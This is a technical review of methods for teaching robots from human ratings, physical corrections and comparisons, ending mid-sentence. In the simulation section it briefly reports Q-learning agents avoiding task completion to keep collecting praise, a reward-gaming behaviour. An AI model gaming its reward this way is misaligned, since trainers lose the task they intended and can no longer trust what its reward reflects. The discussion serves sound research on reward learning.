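The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. A positive rating moves θ in that direction, a negative rating moves it the opposite way, and a rating of zero leaves it unchanged. Suppose a robot stays put with a probability of 80 per cent and moves forward with a probability of 20 per cent. With a step size of 0.1 and the common softmax formula for turning scores into probabilities, a rating of 1 for staying put raises its probability to about 80.6 per cent, and a rating of −1 lowers it to about 79.4 per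 cent.

Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions being rated more often than rare ones. On average, the push in a state is then proportional to Σ f(a) · ∇π(s, a), summed over all actions. If the owner becomes stricter and takes the same amount c off every rating, the average push changes by −c · Σ ∇π(s, a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. So a rising standard does no systematic harm in COACH, as long as it applies equally to every action in that state. In theory, the method works whether people rate by Q or by Q − V.

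This protection holds only for fresh ratings of actions that the current policy chooses. A rating from the first week was relative to that week's policy, so COACH cannot simply reuse it in the fourth.

### When praise weakens a behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case where TAMER fails because it treats ratings as fixed values. They used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which had to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first showed it the ball alone and, when it stayed still, pressed the reward button many times in quick succession. The program added these presses up to a large number. The trainer then taught the robot to drive forward for the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward.

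For example, suppose TAMER predicts a rating of 6 for staying and 4 for driving forward when both objects are in view. The robot stays, and the trainer presses the button once, for a rating of 1. Because 1 is lower than the predicted 6, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying. If the update moves the prediction halfway towards the new rating, it drops to 3.5. That is below the 4 for driving forward, so the robot drives off, even though the trainer meant to praise it for staying. In COACH, any positive rating makes staying more likely.

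A trainer who follows diminishing returns, giving less praise for an action the robot already performs well, creates these conditions without noticing. The same mechanism may explain why TAMER tended to lose earlier behaviours in the main TurtleBot trials, so that the trainer had to repeat old feedback after teaching something new. This is one form of a wider problem, in which new feedback makes a robot lose its ability to perform an old task.

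In those trials the robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to send ratings of +1, +4 or −1. People react with a delay of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which the robot makes several more decisions. COACH therefore applied each rating to an action from six steps earlier. It also kept an eligibility trace, a fading record of earlier actions that lets one rating affect a series of them. An action's weight in this record halved in under half a second for ratings of +1 and −1, but took almost four minutes to halve for +4, long enough to cover an entire manoeuvre.

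With these settings COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked:

- Push–pull: drive towards the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- Hide: back away from a near ball and turn away from a distant one.
- Ball following: drive to the ball.
- Alternate: go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- Cylinder navigation: drive to the cylinder.

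The trainer taught the last of these by luring, a technique from animal training. Once the robot followed the ball, the trainer led it to the cylinder with the ball and then gave a single +4 for the whole route. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at alternate and cylinder navigation. It failed at alternate because, after the cylinder training, the robot had forgotten part of what it knew about the ball. The failure at cylinder navigation, which used a lure, is weaker evidence about policy dependence, since TAMER had no means of rewarding such a long series of actions.

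The trials show that COACH can work on a real robot, but they are weak evidence that it is generally better. The results are qualitative, without success rates or repeated runs. All the training was done by one co-author of the paper, who knew both algorithms and deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback. An ordinary owner might give very different feedback.

### How much depends on the type of feedback?

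MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH and TAMER in simulation, with a program in place of the trainer. They included Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action. The learner had to cross a small grid while avoiding a row of penalty squares. They ran every combination of algorithm and type of feedback 99 times.

When the program gave only the task's own rewards, such as 5 points for reaching the goal, Q-learning did best. COACH did badly at first, but learned reasonable behaviour once it had an eligibility trace. When the program praised every correct step, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Q-learning failed because it adds up future rewards, so it learned to avoid finishing to keep collecting praise.

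COACH did best when the feedback equalled the advantage, as expected, because COACH assumes exactly that kind of feedback. TAMER's median run became comparable after about ten episodes, but 29 per cent of its runs never improved within 100 episodes. Q-learning still performed badly after 100 episodes in 14 per cent of runs. A falling target caused TAMER's failures on the TurtleBot, but these results don't show that it did so here. The TAMER rule printed for this test adds a fraction of each rating to the old prediction rather than moving the prediction towards the rating.

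Designers rarely know in advance how an owner will give feedback, so a method that tolerates several types would be safer. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied COACH under three types in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. In reward feedback, the trainer rates only the immediate result of an action. In policy feedback, she gives 1 if the action is the one she wanted and 0 otherwise. In advantage feedback, she compares the action with the robot's current policy.

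Shah and colleagues found a fault in COACH, which leaves the discount factor γ out of its updates. This factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, and a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much. In one of their examples, the robot can go left for a reward of 4 and then 10, or right for 10 and then nothing. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10, so the robot should go left only if γ is above 0.6. COACH always behaves as if γ were 1, so it can settle on a poor policy under reward and policy feedback. For advantage feedback, Shah and colleagues accept the original argument that COACH should converge.

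The variant E-COACH multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and keeps the eligibility trace at full strength until the episode ends. It provably converges under all three types of feedback. For policy feedback, the idea is that a robot that always does what the trainer wants collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every deviation removes a term. For advantage feedback, the full-strength trace lets ratings of later actions affect earlier ones. This adds noise but doesn't bias the updates, because the advantage of a future action averages zero under the current policy.

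Convergence here may mean stopping at a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy although a large one might. The proof also assumes that the trainer applies her type of feedback consistently. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid with ten runs per method, E-COACH and Q-learning did well under all three types of feedback, while TAMER did poorly under reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback. Q-learning had often done poorly with advantage feedback in the 2017 simulation. Shah and colleagues argue that TAMER could in principle keep up with a changing scale if it learned fast enough, since the best action always has the highest advantage. How badly a moving standard affects a learner with fixed targets seems to depend on the task and the speed of learning.

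People do not keep to one type of feedback. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions, others mostly punished wrong ones, and some hardly reacted. Their experience training pets affected their strategies. Other researchers changed what people meant by silence by changing only the instructions. When an owner stops praising the quiet closing, she may be satisfied or she may have left the room.

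### Newer evidence from people

The advantage also assumes that the trainer knows what the robot usually does. She can't look inside the policy, so she has to estimate the robot's usual behaviour from the attempts she sees. If she has missed a week of progress, she may praise a thud that is now worse than its usual attempt. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies the closely related problem of how users can judge whether their feedback has improved a policy, and notes that researchers have studied this less than how machines learn from people.

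*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) offers more direct evidence that people's ratings shift during training. Ji and Chen analysed ratings from 50 people who each watched agents learn three virtual tasks: bowling, finding treasure and hide-and-seek. People rated the agent continuously during sessions of five or ten minutes. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. They used an image-recognition network to find clips that looked alike but came from different times, and these often had very different ratings. The pattern was less clear in bowling.

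That result is consistent with people raising their standards, but it would also appear if they were inattentive or slow to move the control. Separating these explanations would require showing that ratings of the same behaviour fall as the agent improves, and Ji and Chen do not report such a test. Clips that look alike can also differ in ways that matter to the viewer. The dog experiment had far less material, but it is the better test of policy dependence because it held the action constant and varied what came before.

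Ji and Chen's remedy is useful whatever the cause. They assume that a person's standard hardly changes within five seconds, so they compare the ten ratings given in that window with one another. They treat differences of less than 5 per cent of the scale as ties and fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to the 45 comparisons. With ratings from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, agents trained this way did better in all three tasks than agents whose reward model predicted the ratings directly. With ratings from all 50 people, they did slightly worse in the treasure task. Performance also dropped when the researchers compared ratings from across the whole session instead of only within the same window. Drifting standards could explain this drop, but so could growing tiredness.

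### Storing what the rating was relative to

The main danger of pooling feedback from many rounds is that the reward model treats relative judgments as absolute ones. Suppose the owner's ratings equal the advantages in the table. In the first week, she rates a slam at −0.8 and a thud at 5.2. In the fourth week, she rates a thud at −3.3 and a quiet closing at 0.7. If a program fits one fixed score to each movement, the thud gets 0.95, the quiet closing 0.7 and the slam −0.8. The thud scores highest, although she preferred the quiet closing throughout. The quiet closing scores lower because the arm learned it late, when her standard was already high.

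The same four ratings are consistent when stored as comparisons. In the first week the thud was better than the slam, and in the fourth week the quiet closing was better than the thud. Rewards of 0 for the slam, 6 for the thud and 10 for the quiet closing satisfy both comparisons, so the apparent contradiction came from storing the feedback as individual scores.

A thumbs-up should therefore enter the pool of comparisons as "better than what you did before", paired with an example of the robot's earlier behaviour. Each record would need the segment the owner judged, a segment from the robot's recent attempts in a similar situation, the verdict and the date. The Bradley–Terry loss can then use the pair like any other comparison. The reference is easier to find for physical corrections, since a push changes a movement the arm was already making. This rule follows from MacGlashan and colleagues'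 account of feedback, but they did not train a reward model this way, and it would need testing with real owners.

The paper's own data suggest that the method could misinterpret some ratings. People criticised the dog that was no worse than before, so a thumbs-down does not always mean "worse than last time". If the program paired the criticised step with an identical earlier one, it would learn nothing from the comparison, and the criticism would be lost. If the two segments differed in some irrelevant detail, such as the light in the kitchen, the reward model might attribute the criticism to that detail. An owner who rates on a fixed scale causes the opposite problem, since she may praise a good closing that was slightly worse than the one before. Keeping the original rating as well is safer, because the program can then reinterpret it later.

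Even a well-kept record doesn't always show whether someone has raised their standard or changed their preference. If the owner starts to criticise the arm for closing the drawer with a thud, she may expect more from it, or she may have discovered that the worn latch only catches when the drawer is slammed. Showing her a thud and a slam side by side would settle the question, because she would pick the slam only if her preference had reversed.

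## What does a physical correction tell the robot?

A push gives the robot more information than a thumbs-down, which leaves it to work out what the owner would have preferred. If the owner presses the robot's arm down towards the table while it carries a cup past her, she shows it a direction, and the robot has a record of the movement she changed. But lowering the arm may also swing it closer to her body, and the push alone doesn't show which of these changes she wanted.

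### From a push to new weights

Many robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. They give way like a spring, then return to the planned path as soon as the person lets go. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed using the push as evidence about the reward instead. Their method uses a weighted sum of features supplied by a designer and has three steps:

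1. The program bends the robot's planned trajectory smoothly in the direction of the push. The bent plan stands for the movement the person seems to want.
2. It adds up the features along both plans and moves the weights by a step size times the difference.
3. The robot plans again with the new weights and continues the task.

If w is the list of weights, Φ the list of feature totals and α the step size, the second step is

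new w = old w + α · [Φ(bent plan) − Φ(original plan)].

The rule comes from a model of the person much like the Bradley–Terry model. A push is more probable when the bent plan has a higher reward and less probable when pushing takes more effort. Bajcsy and colleagues look for the most probable weights, assuming these lie near the starting ones. The effort penalty doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out and leaves only the difference in features.

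Suppose the arm has two features, "close to the table" and "far from the person", with starting weights of 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.5. The owner first presses the arm down, which also brings it closer to her. Then she pushes it away without changing its height.

| | Close to the table | Far from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0 | 1 |
| Change in features from the first push | 1 | −1 |
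| Weights after the first push | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in features from the second push | 0 | 1 |
| Weights after the second push | 0.5 | 1 |

The two pushes contradict each other on the second feature, since the first brings the arm closer to her and the second moves it away. Their sum is (1, 0), which means the arm should just stay lower. The second push corrects a side effect of the first. If she had stopped after the first push, the arm would have kept only half its original weight on staying away from her.

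The final weights are the starting weights plus α times the sum of all the differences, so an early push keeps its full effect until an opposite push cancels it. But if the owner changes her mind, she may have less to undo with pushes than she did with comparisons. She stops pushing once the arm does what she wants, so her pushes don't accumulate as her nine answers about the right side did.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. The arm started with the wrong weights, so it tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants first saw the desired movement, then had to guide the arm to it with as little force as possible. With the learning arm, they used significantly less force and contact time than with an arm that only gave way and sprang back, and the movement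 came closer to the desired one. They rated the learning arm much better at understanding them (5.1 against 1.7 on a seven-point scale) but not more predictable. In each task the reward had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting, so a push could change little else by accident.

Side effects become more likely with more features. Ngui and colleagues describe a later version of the method that updates only the feature the push changed most, which reduced unintended learning. That rule would not determine which feature to update in the example above, because the first push changes both equally.

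### Pushes that belong together

Sometimes a person can't correct a robot without causing a side effect. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms that carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm squeezes or stretches the bag, and then moving the second restores its shape. A robot that learns from each push alone would conclude from the first one that the shape of the bag doesn't matter.

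Li and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence. For a candidate set of weights w and K pushes so far, they define an auxiliary reward, which they call the accumulated evidence:

D(w) = Σ δ^(K−k) · R_k(w) − c · Σ |u_k|².

Both sums run over the pushes, k = 1 to K. R_k(w) is the total reward, under the candidate weights w, of the plan as changed by the first k pushes, and |u_k| is the strength of push k. The constant c sets how heavily effort is penalized, and δ makes earlier stages count for less. The first sum reflects the assumption that people care about the intermediate stages and won't crush the groceries to save a push. The second reflects the assumption that they avoid unnecessary effort.

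The program then compares D(w) with D*(w), the highest value any sequence of K pushes could have reached under the same weights. The probability of the observed sequence is roughly proportional to exp(D(w) − D*(w)). Even the best sequence for someone who cares about both the goal and the bag includes a slight squeeze, so the squeeze is no longer evidence that she doesn't care about the bag. Finding the best sequences is slow, so the program does it in advance for a set of candidate weights.

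The same reasoning applies to the cup. If the person cared only about the arm's height, the second push would have been wasted effort, which makes that explanation less probable.

In an in-person study, nine people corrected two real robot arms carrying a bag, in five attempts each. The program had to pick the right set of weights from three candidates. It succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts when it used the sequence of corrections, and in 53 per cent when it compared only the final trajectory with the original. When it treated every push as independent, it succeeded in 31 per cent, no better than guessing. Under that assumption, the right candidate sometimes led at first but fell behind as more corrections came in.

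Li and colleagues also ran a remote study in which 15 people steered simulated robots with the arrow keys in a web browser. With one robot, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence, because people could correct the path almost completely. With two robots, the accuracy of the method using the final trajectory dropped well below that of the sequence method.

In both studies the researchers told participants which preferences to teach, and the two-robot tasks made a clean correction impossible, which favours a method designed for that situation. With a single arm, a program that compares only the final movement with the original may work almost as well, although the robot then learns nothing until the task is over. In either case, a program that looks for changes of mind should first group the pushes from one attempt, because two opposite pushes a few seconds apart are more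 likely to be two parts of one request than a reversal.

### Better than what it replaced

A person who grabs the arm in a hurry may only want to prevent an accident, so the movement she produces need not be one she would choose at leisure. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, therefore assume only that the corrected movement was better than what the robot would otherwise have done. They turn each correction into two kinds of comparisons:

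- The corrected movement is better than the rest of the robot's plan. The program compares the two movements either as wholes or at 30 matching stages.
- Before the intervention, the robot's movement got steadily worse, so each moment was better than the next. In an alternative version, the movement improved up to some hidden peak and then got worse.

A small neural network learns to score moments so that its scores agree with these comparisons. Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections people made while a real robot arm put coloured shapes into holes. They report 120 participants, although the published study they cite for the data had 60.

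Nobody can observe how much a person values each moment, so the researchers tested the scores indirectly. In one test, goal inference, the program had to work out where the person wanted the shape to go on a grid of positions one centimetre apart. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the program's probabilities match the target distribution exactly. In the other test, the program had to forecast how many seconds remained before the person would step in.

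| Comparisons used for training | Mismatch in goal inference | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| After the intervention, as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After the intervention, stage by stage | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before it, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before it, peak and decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

These figures come from the tests the researchers used to choose their final design. People's actions after stepping in were the best evidence of their goal, and the timing of the intervention was more useful for predicting when they would step in again. A plain weighted sum of features did far worse at inferring the goal, with mismatches between 1.6 and 2.9.

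The final system used two networks, one trained on the stage-by-stage comparisons and one on the steady decline. It did well in both tests, though not significantly better than the best single network in either. It also did about as well on people whose corrections it had not seen in training. But training used the true target positions, and Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the scores to control a robot, so their results show what information corrections contain but not whether a robot would behave better with it.

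Reading every push as a comparison also has a drawback, as the cup example shows. "The bent plan was better than the original" requires w₁ > w₂ for the first push and w₂ > 0 for the second. Weights of (2, 1) satisfy both, so there is no contradiction, but the learner now places more weight on height than on distance from the owner, which she never asked for. The summed update ended at (0.5, 1), which breaks the first condition because the second push had cancelled the side effect. She would instead agree that the plan after both pushes was better than the original. This problem matters less in Wang and Fitzgerald's data because people could guide the arm through a longer movement.

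### When do people step in?

Comparisons from before the intervention are only as reliable as the person's timing, which depends on the robot. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each supervised 64 placements by a robot arm. The arm was programmed to succeed in 25 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 75 per cent for the other half. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed a fixed programme.

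| | Arm that planned to succeed in 25% | Arm that planned to succeed in 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of the movement left at the correction, with direct motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |

People corrected the competent arm earlier than the incompetent one, and more often when it didn't need correcting, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and let it continue. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. This resembles policy-dependent praise, in which people also judge a robot against its usual performance. Each participant saw only one level of competence, so the study doesn't show how one person's corrections change as a robot improves.

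The arm also moved in three styles: directly to its target, in a "legible" way that revealed the target early, or in a way that hid the target. The researchers found no evidence that legible motion made people step in earlier or predict failures more accurately. Pushing harder was weakly associated with correcting the arm more precisely. With the incompetent arm, this association was even weaker for legible motion than for direct motion.

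The error rates also help show what it means when people don't correct the robot. Out of 100 attempts by the incompetent arm, 75 were heading for failure, and people left about 8 of those uncorrected, along with 24 or 25 successes. So roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures. For the competent arm, the same calculation gives about 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues report quite different shares, 4.1 per cent for the incompetent arm and 7.1 per cent for the competent one, and advise against reading silence as approval when the robot is competent. These shares are hard to reconcile with their own error rates, which imply that uncorrected attempts fail more often when the robot is incompetent.

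They also advise giving less weight to the movement before a correction when the robot is incompetent. People waited so long to correct the incompetent arm that most of the movement they had allowed may already have been wrong. Wang and Fitzgerald kept only corrections from the first 90 per cent of the planned movement. If people's timing in their data was similar, this removed most corrections of the incompetent arm. Their forecasts may therefore work less well for the owner of a new robot, which makes the most mistakes in its early rounds.

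### Pushes that the robot's features cannot explain

The update rule always changes some weight, even if the owner is pushing for a reason that the robot has no feature for. To detect such pushes, Bobu and colleagues use a confidence measure based on wasted effort. The program calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, then compares it with the actual push:

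confidence = k / (2λ · (|actual push|² − |smallest push|²)),

where k is the number of directions in which a person can push and λ is the cost of effort.

Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, k is 2 and λ is 1. The owner pushes down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 0.2. A straight push down with a force of 1 would have had the same effect on height, so the difference in the formula is 1.04 − 1 = 0.04 and the confidence is 25. If the sideways force is 2 instead, the difference is 5 − 1 = 4 and the confidence drops to 0.25. Most of that push had no effect on height, so she was probably trying to correct something else.

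Bobu and colleagues used pushes whose purpose they knew to estimate how high the confidence tends to be when the robot has the right feature and when it lacks it. The program uses these estimates to scale the ordinary weight change by a factor between 0 (no change) and 1 (the full change). It does this separately for each feature because people often change several by accident. This should also help with the cup, because a mostly downward push is an efficient way to lower the arm but an inefficient way to bring it closer to the owner. The weight for closeness should therefore change less.

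To test the measure, 12 people each corrected a feature that the researchers named, such as the angle of a cup. The researchers then varied which features the robot had when it analysed the recordings. The robot's confidence was significantly higher when it had the relevant feature. Pushes that the robot could not explain still changed the other features noticeably, so the ordinary update would have learned something false from them. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on the method, reports that the method also reduced such unintended learning in a study where people corrected a moving arm.

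The method can assign high confidence to a wrong explanation when two features change together. Another 12 people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from their body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. Low confidence is ambiguous too, because a clumsy push and a push the robot's features can't explain both waste effort. If the owner changes her mind about a known feature, her push can be efficient, so the confidence measure won't reveal the change.

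### Teaching the missing feature

If the robot ignores a push it can't explain, it avoids learning the wrong thing, but it still doesn't learn what the owner wanted. Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets the owner teach the robot the missing feature. As Ngui and colleagues describe it, she moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to beside it. A few of these "feature traces" train a neural network whose output should fall along every trace. A Bradley–Terry loss enforces this and encourages the network to give all the starting points similar values, and likewise all the end points.

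Once the robot has the new feature, it could reinterpret old corrections, but only if the program has stored the trajectories. The basic update keeps only the current weights, so the robot can't identify which of them came from a push it misinterpreted.

Feature traces can also be ambiguous. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui and colleagues propose scene edits, such as moving the laptop instead, which can separate the two effects. Their main model describes the scene by each object's type, its properties (such as whether a cup is open), and the position of the robot's hand relative to it. Moving the laptop to the left then changes the hand's relative position in the same way as moving the hand to the right, so the model can learn from both kinds of edit.

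The researchers compared this relational model with FERL and with models that infer the relations between objects themselves. When a cup stood next to the laptop, none of the models could learn from arm movements that only the laptop mattered. They all treated the area around both objects as something to avoid. When the training examples moved the laptop instead, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. The models that inferred the relations marked too wide an area, and FERL could not connect the feature to the laptop.

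In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. FERL learned the same rule for open and closed cups because it has no input for properties like whether a cup is open. The other models learned the distinction, and those that inferred the relations on their own made almost no error with the closed cup.

The researchers generated all the examples themselves, so the experiments don't show whether owners would find it natural to correct a robot arm by moving a laptop. Owners also can't express a preference about speed or posture by moving objects, so they would still have to correct the arm directly for those. Designers had to label each object's properties by hand.

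### Removing one person's corrections

Every correction so far starts from what the robot was about to do, which earlier corrections have shaped. If the owner's partner trained the arm before she did, her corrections may include some of what he taught it. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) examined this by trying to remove one user's influence from a robot that several users had corrected in turn. The study used scripted users in two simulated tasks, one involving delivery and the other an arm with three joints. The robot learned by imitating the corrected actions, without a reward model.

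Their simulated users corrected the robot in one of two ways. In a takeover, the user controls the robot completely until the attempt ends. With a nudge, the user only shifts the robot's action part of the way:

recorded action = (1 − strength) · robot's action + strength · user's preferred action.

Suppose the partner has taught the arm to pass 10 centimetres to the right of its original path, and the owner wants it to pass 4 centimetres to the right. If she takes over, the robot records 4, whatever he taught it. If she nudges it with a strength of 0.3, it records 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 4 = 8.2. If he had never trained the arm, the robot would have recorded 0.3 · 4 = 1.2 from the same nudge, so deleting his corrections doesn't remove their effect on the data from her nudge.

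In a simulation, researchers can rerun the whole history without one user to see what the robot should be like after removal. With takeovers, Pathak and Krishna came as close to that robot as random variation in training allows by repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order. Mixing the same corrections together and training on them in one pass did not work as well, because it lost the original order, in which the robot trained on the latest sessions last. By contrast, order does not affect the pooled loss for comparisons.

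With nudges of medium strength, none of the methods tested recovered the robot that training without the removed user would have produced. At a strength of 0.3, repeating the sessions in order left the robot 1.5 times as far from that target as random variation would explain in the delivery task, and 1.7 times as far with the arm. Replacing the recorded nudges with the users' true preferred actions, which are available only in simulation, barely reduced the distance. The removed user had also changed which situations the other users encountered and corrected, and the records don't include the corrections those users would have made in other situations.

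As a check, the researchers had every user correct the original robot, before it had learned from anyone else, so that no correction could depend on an earlier user. In the delivery task, this halved the error of one-pass training with nudges but made no difference with takeovers. With the arm, it also reduced the error with takeovers by about a quarter. Takeovers therefore depend partly on earlier corrections, since what earlier users taught the robot affects where and why a later user steps in.

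The differences were small compared with the random variation, and the users never changed their minds. But the formula for nudges doesn't depend on who gave the earlier corrections. If the owner used to want the arm on the right and now nudges it to the left, her new corrections still partly record her old preference. A program could reduce the problem by storing the robot's own action with each correction, which would at least show which way she moved the arm.

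Old takeovers can also preserve a habit if they stay in the training data. In one test, a user who was later removed had taught the robot to prefer one of two gaps in a wall, and all the remaining users preferred the other. Before further training, the robot used the removed user's gap 66 percentage points more often than it would have without that user. After eight more rounds of corrections from the others, the excess was still 10 points. When Pathak and Krishna deleted the removed user's old corrections and changed nothing else, the excess fell to 1 point.

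## How can a robot take on a new preference without losing its task?

A robot arm that learns from a few hundred comparisons that a drawer's owner wants it to push from the right may stop closing drawers altogether, even though she still wants the drawer shut. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting. The reward model overfits to the new preferences, so a policy that maximises it no longer performs the original task.

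A refinement adds a second reward to the first:

new reward = original reward + style reward.

In a simulated drawer task, the original reward function rewards the arm for closing the drawer. The style reward is zero while the arm is on the right of the scene and becomes more negative the further it moves to the left. A program with access to both functions answered the comparisons according to their sum, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. The reward model had to learn the style preference from those answers without losing the original task.

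### What the new comparisons leave out

The original reward model had learned from 5,000 scripted comparisons, while there were only 200 new comparisons between closing from the right and closing from the left. Ordinary fine-tuning continues training on the new answers and can change every weight in the network.

Suppose the model first gives a total of 10 to closing the drawer from either side and 0 to an attempt that leaves it open. After fine-tuning, it might give 12 to closing from the right, 10 to closing from the left and 0 to leaving the drawer open. It could just as well give the same totals to the two closings but 15 to leaving the drawer open. The loss is the same in both cases, because the new comparisons contain only closings and the model predicts their answers with a probability of 88 per cent either way. In the second case, though, a robot that sought the highest total would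 leave the drawer open.

Errors like this are likely because the same weights produce all the scores. Raising the score for closing the drawer from the right also shifts the scores of everything else, and the easiest way to fit 200 answers may be to reward anything the arm does on the right. When Marta and colleagues mapped the fine-tuned model's scores, only a narrow region of states and actions still had a high reward. In their example, a policy that follows those scores avoids the left side but may push the table from the right instead of pushing the drawer.

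### A small correction on top of frozen weights

Their remedy, FLoRA, uses low-rank adaptation, a technique from language models. Each layer of the reward model multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. FLoRA adapts each hidden layer in four steps:

1. It freezes W, so that training can't alter it.
2. It adds the product of two narrow matrices, so the layer uses W + BA in place of W.
3. It fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, and the model starts with exactly its old scores.
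4. It fits A and B to the new comparisons with the usual cross-entropy loss.

Only one of the two matrices can start at zero, because the gradient of each contains the other as a factor. If both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

The reward model has hidden layers of 256 units, so a matrix between two of them holds 65,536 weights. Marta and colleagues used a rank of 16, which makes A a 16 × 256 matrix and B a 256 × 16 matrix. Together they hold 8,192 numbers, an eighth as many. A forms 16 weighted combinations of the layer's inputs and B maps them to its outputs, so the correction can respond only to those 16 combinations.

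This makes overfitting harder but not impossible. The correction still affects states that the new comparisons never covered, where there is no feedback to test it. But the old weights don't change, so removing BA restores the old reward model exactly. A designer can also multiply BA by a number to set how strongly it counts. In a simulated running task, a larger multiplier gave more of the new style and less of the original reward.

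### Did the robots keep their task?

Marta and colleagues compared FLoRA with fine-tuning, co-training and SURF. Co-training fits the reward model to the old and new comparisons together. SURF creates extra training examples by cropping segments and by labelling pairs on which the reward model is already confident. The table gives the average return (total reward per attempt) over five runs of the drawer task, separately for the original and style rewards. The best possible style return is zero.

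| Method | Original, 200 answers | Style, 200 answers | Original, 400 answers | Style, 400 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 3576 | −94 | 4622 | −3.9 |
| SURF | 3506 | −126 | 4203 | −1.0 |
| Co-training | 2432 | −29 | 3663 | −3.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 2971 | −18 | 3412 | −10.7 |

With 200 answers, FLoRA kept more of the original return than fine-tuning but learned much less of the style. The margins on original return are wide, at ±927 for FLoRA and ±854 for fine-tuning. With 400 answers, FLoRA beat fine-tuning on both measures, although SURF and co-training did slightly better than FLoRA on style.

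An arm that stays on the right and never touches the drawer gets a perfect style return of zero, so fine-tuning's −18 may come partly from attempts that neglected the drawer. Marta and colleagues also add the original and style returns, and report that FLoRA's sum was about 19 per cent higher on average. Style hardly affects that sum, because the original return runs into the thousands and the largest style penalty is 126.

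Across six simulated tasks, each tested with two amounts of feedback, FLoRA kept more of the return on the original task than fine-tuning in all 12 cases and did better on style in eight. Combining FLoRA with SURF kept more of the original return than SURF alone in all 12 cases and improved the style return in 11.

Results on two real robots were more mixed. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, first learned in simulation to follow a person. After 100 comparisons that favoured staying on a particular side, the researchers tested each method's policy in 20 attempts on the real robot.

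| | FLoRA | SURF | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came within half a metre of the goal | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Needed Spot's built-in collision avoidance | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF succeeded most often but nearly hit the person in 40 per cent of attempts. Fine-tuning succeeded in only 10 per cent of attempts, but its average distance from the goal was almost the same as FLoRA's. Its 18 failures must have ended 0.68 metres or less from the goal on average, so many of them were just outside the half-metre limit.

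The other robot, a Franka arm, had to close a drawer slowly. With FLoRA, it pushed the drawer in by an average of 2.58 centimetres, compared with 1.40 with SURF and 0.05 with fine-tuning, and it also moved the most slowly. None of the methods closed the drawer, because the real drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one. Each average covers only six attempts.

Scripted reward functions also supplied the labels for the real robots. The researchers say it made no difference when they answered the questions themselves, but they knew exactly which style they wanted. An owner who is still working out what she wants may give answers that don't fit any simple style reward.

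### How far did the reward move?

A robot can get a poor return because its reward model is damaged or because reinforcement learning failed to maximise a good one. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance to separate these two causes. It compares two reward functions without training a policy.

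Comparing the raw reward values would be misleading, because different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ is any function that rates states, and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is higher near the drawer, for example, the arm earns points for approaching and loses them again for retreating.

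EPIC removes these differences in two steps. For every movement from s to s′, it first corrects the reward by the average rewards that the same function gives for leaving s and for leaving s′. Shaping changes these averages by amounts that cancel its effect on the movement itself. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected functions over a sample of movements, which ignores differences in scale. The distance is

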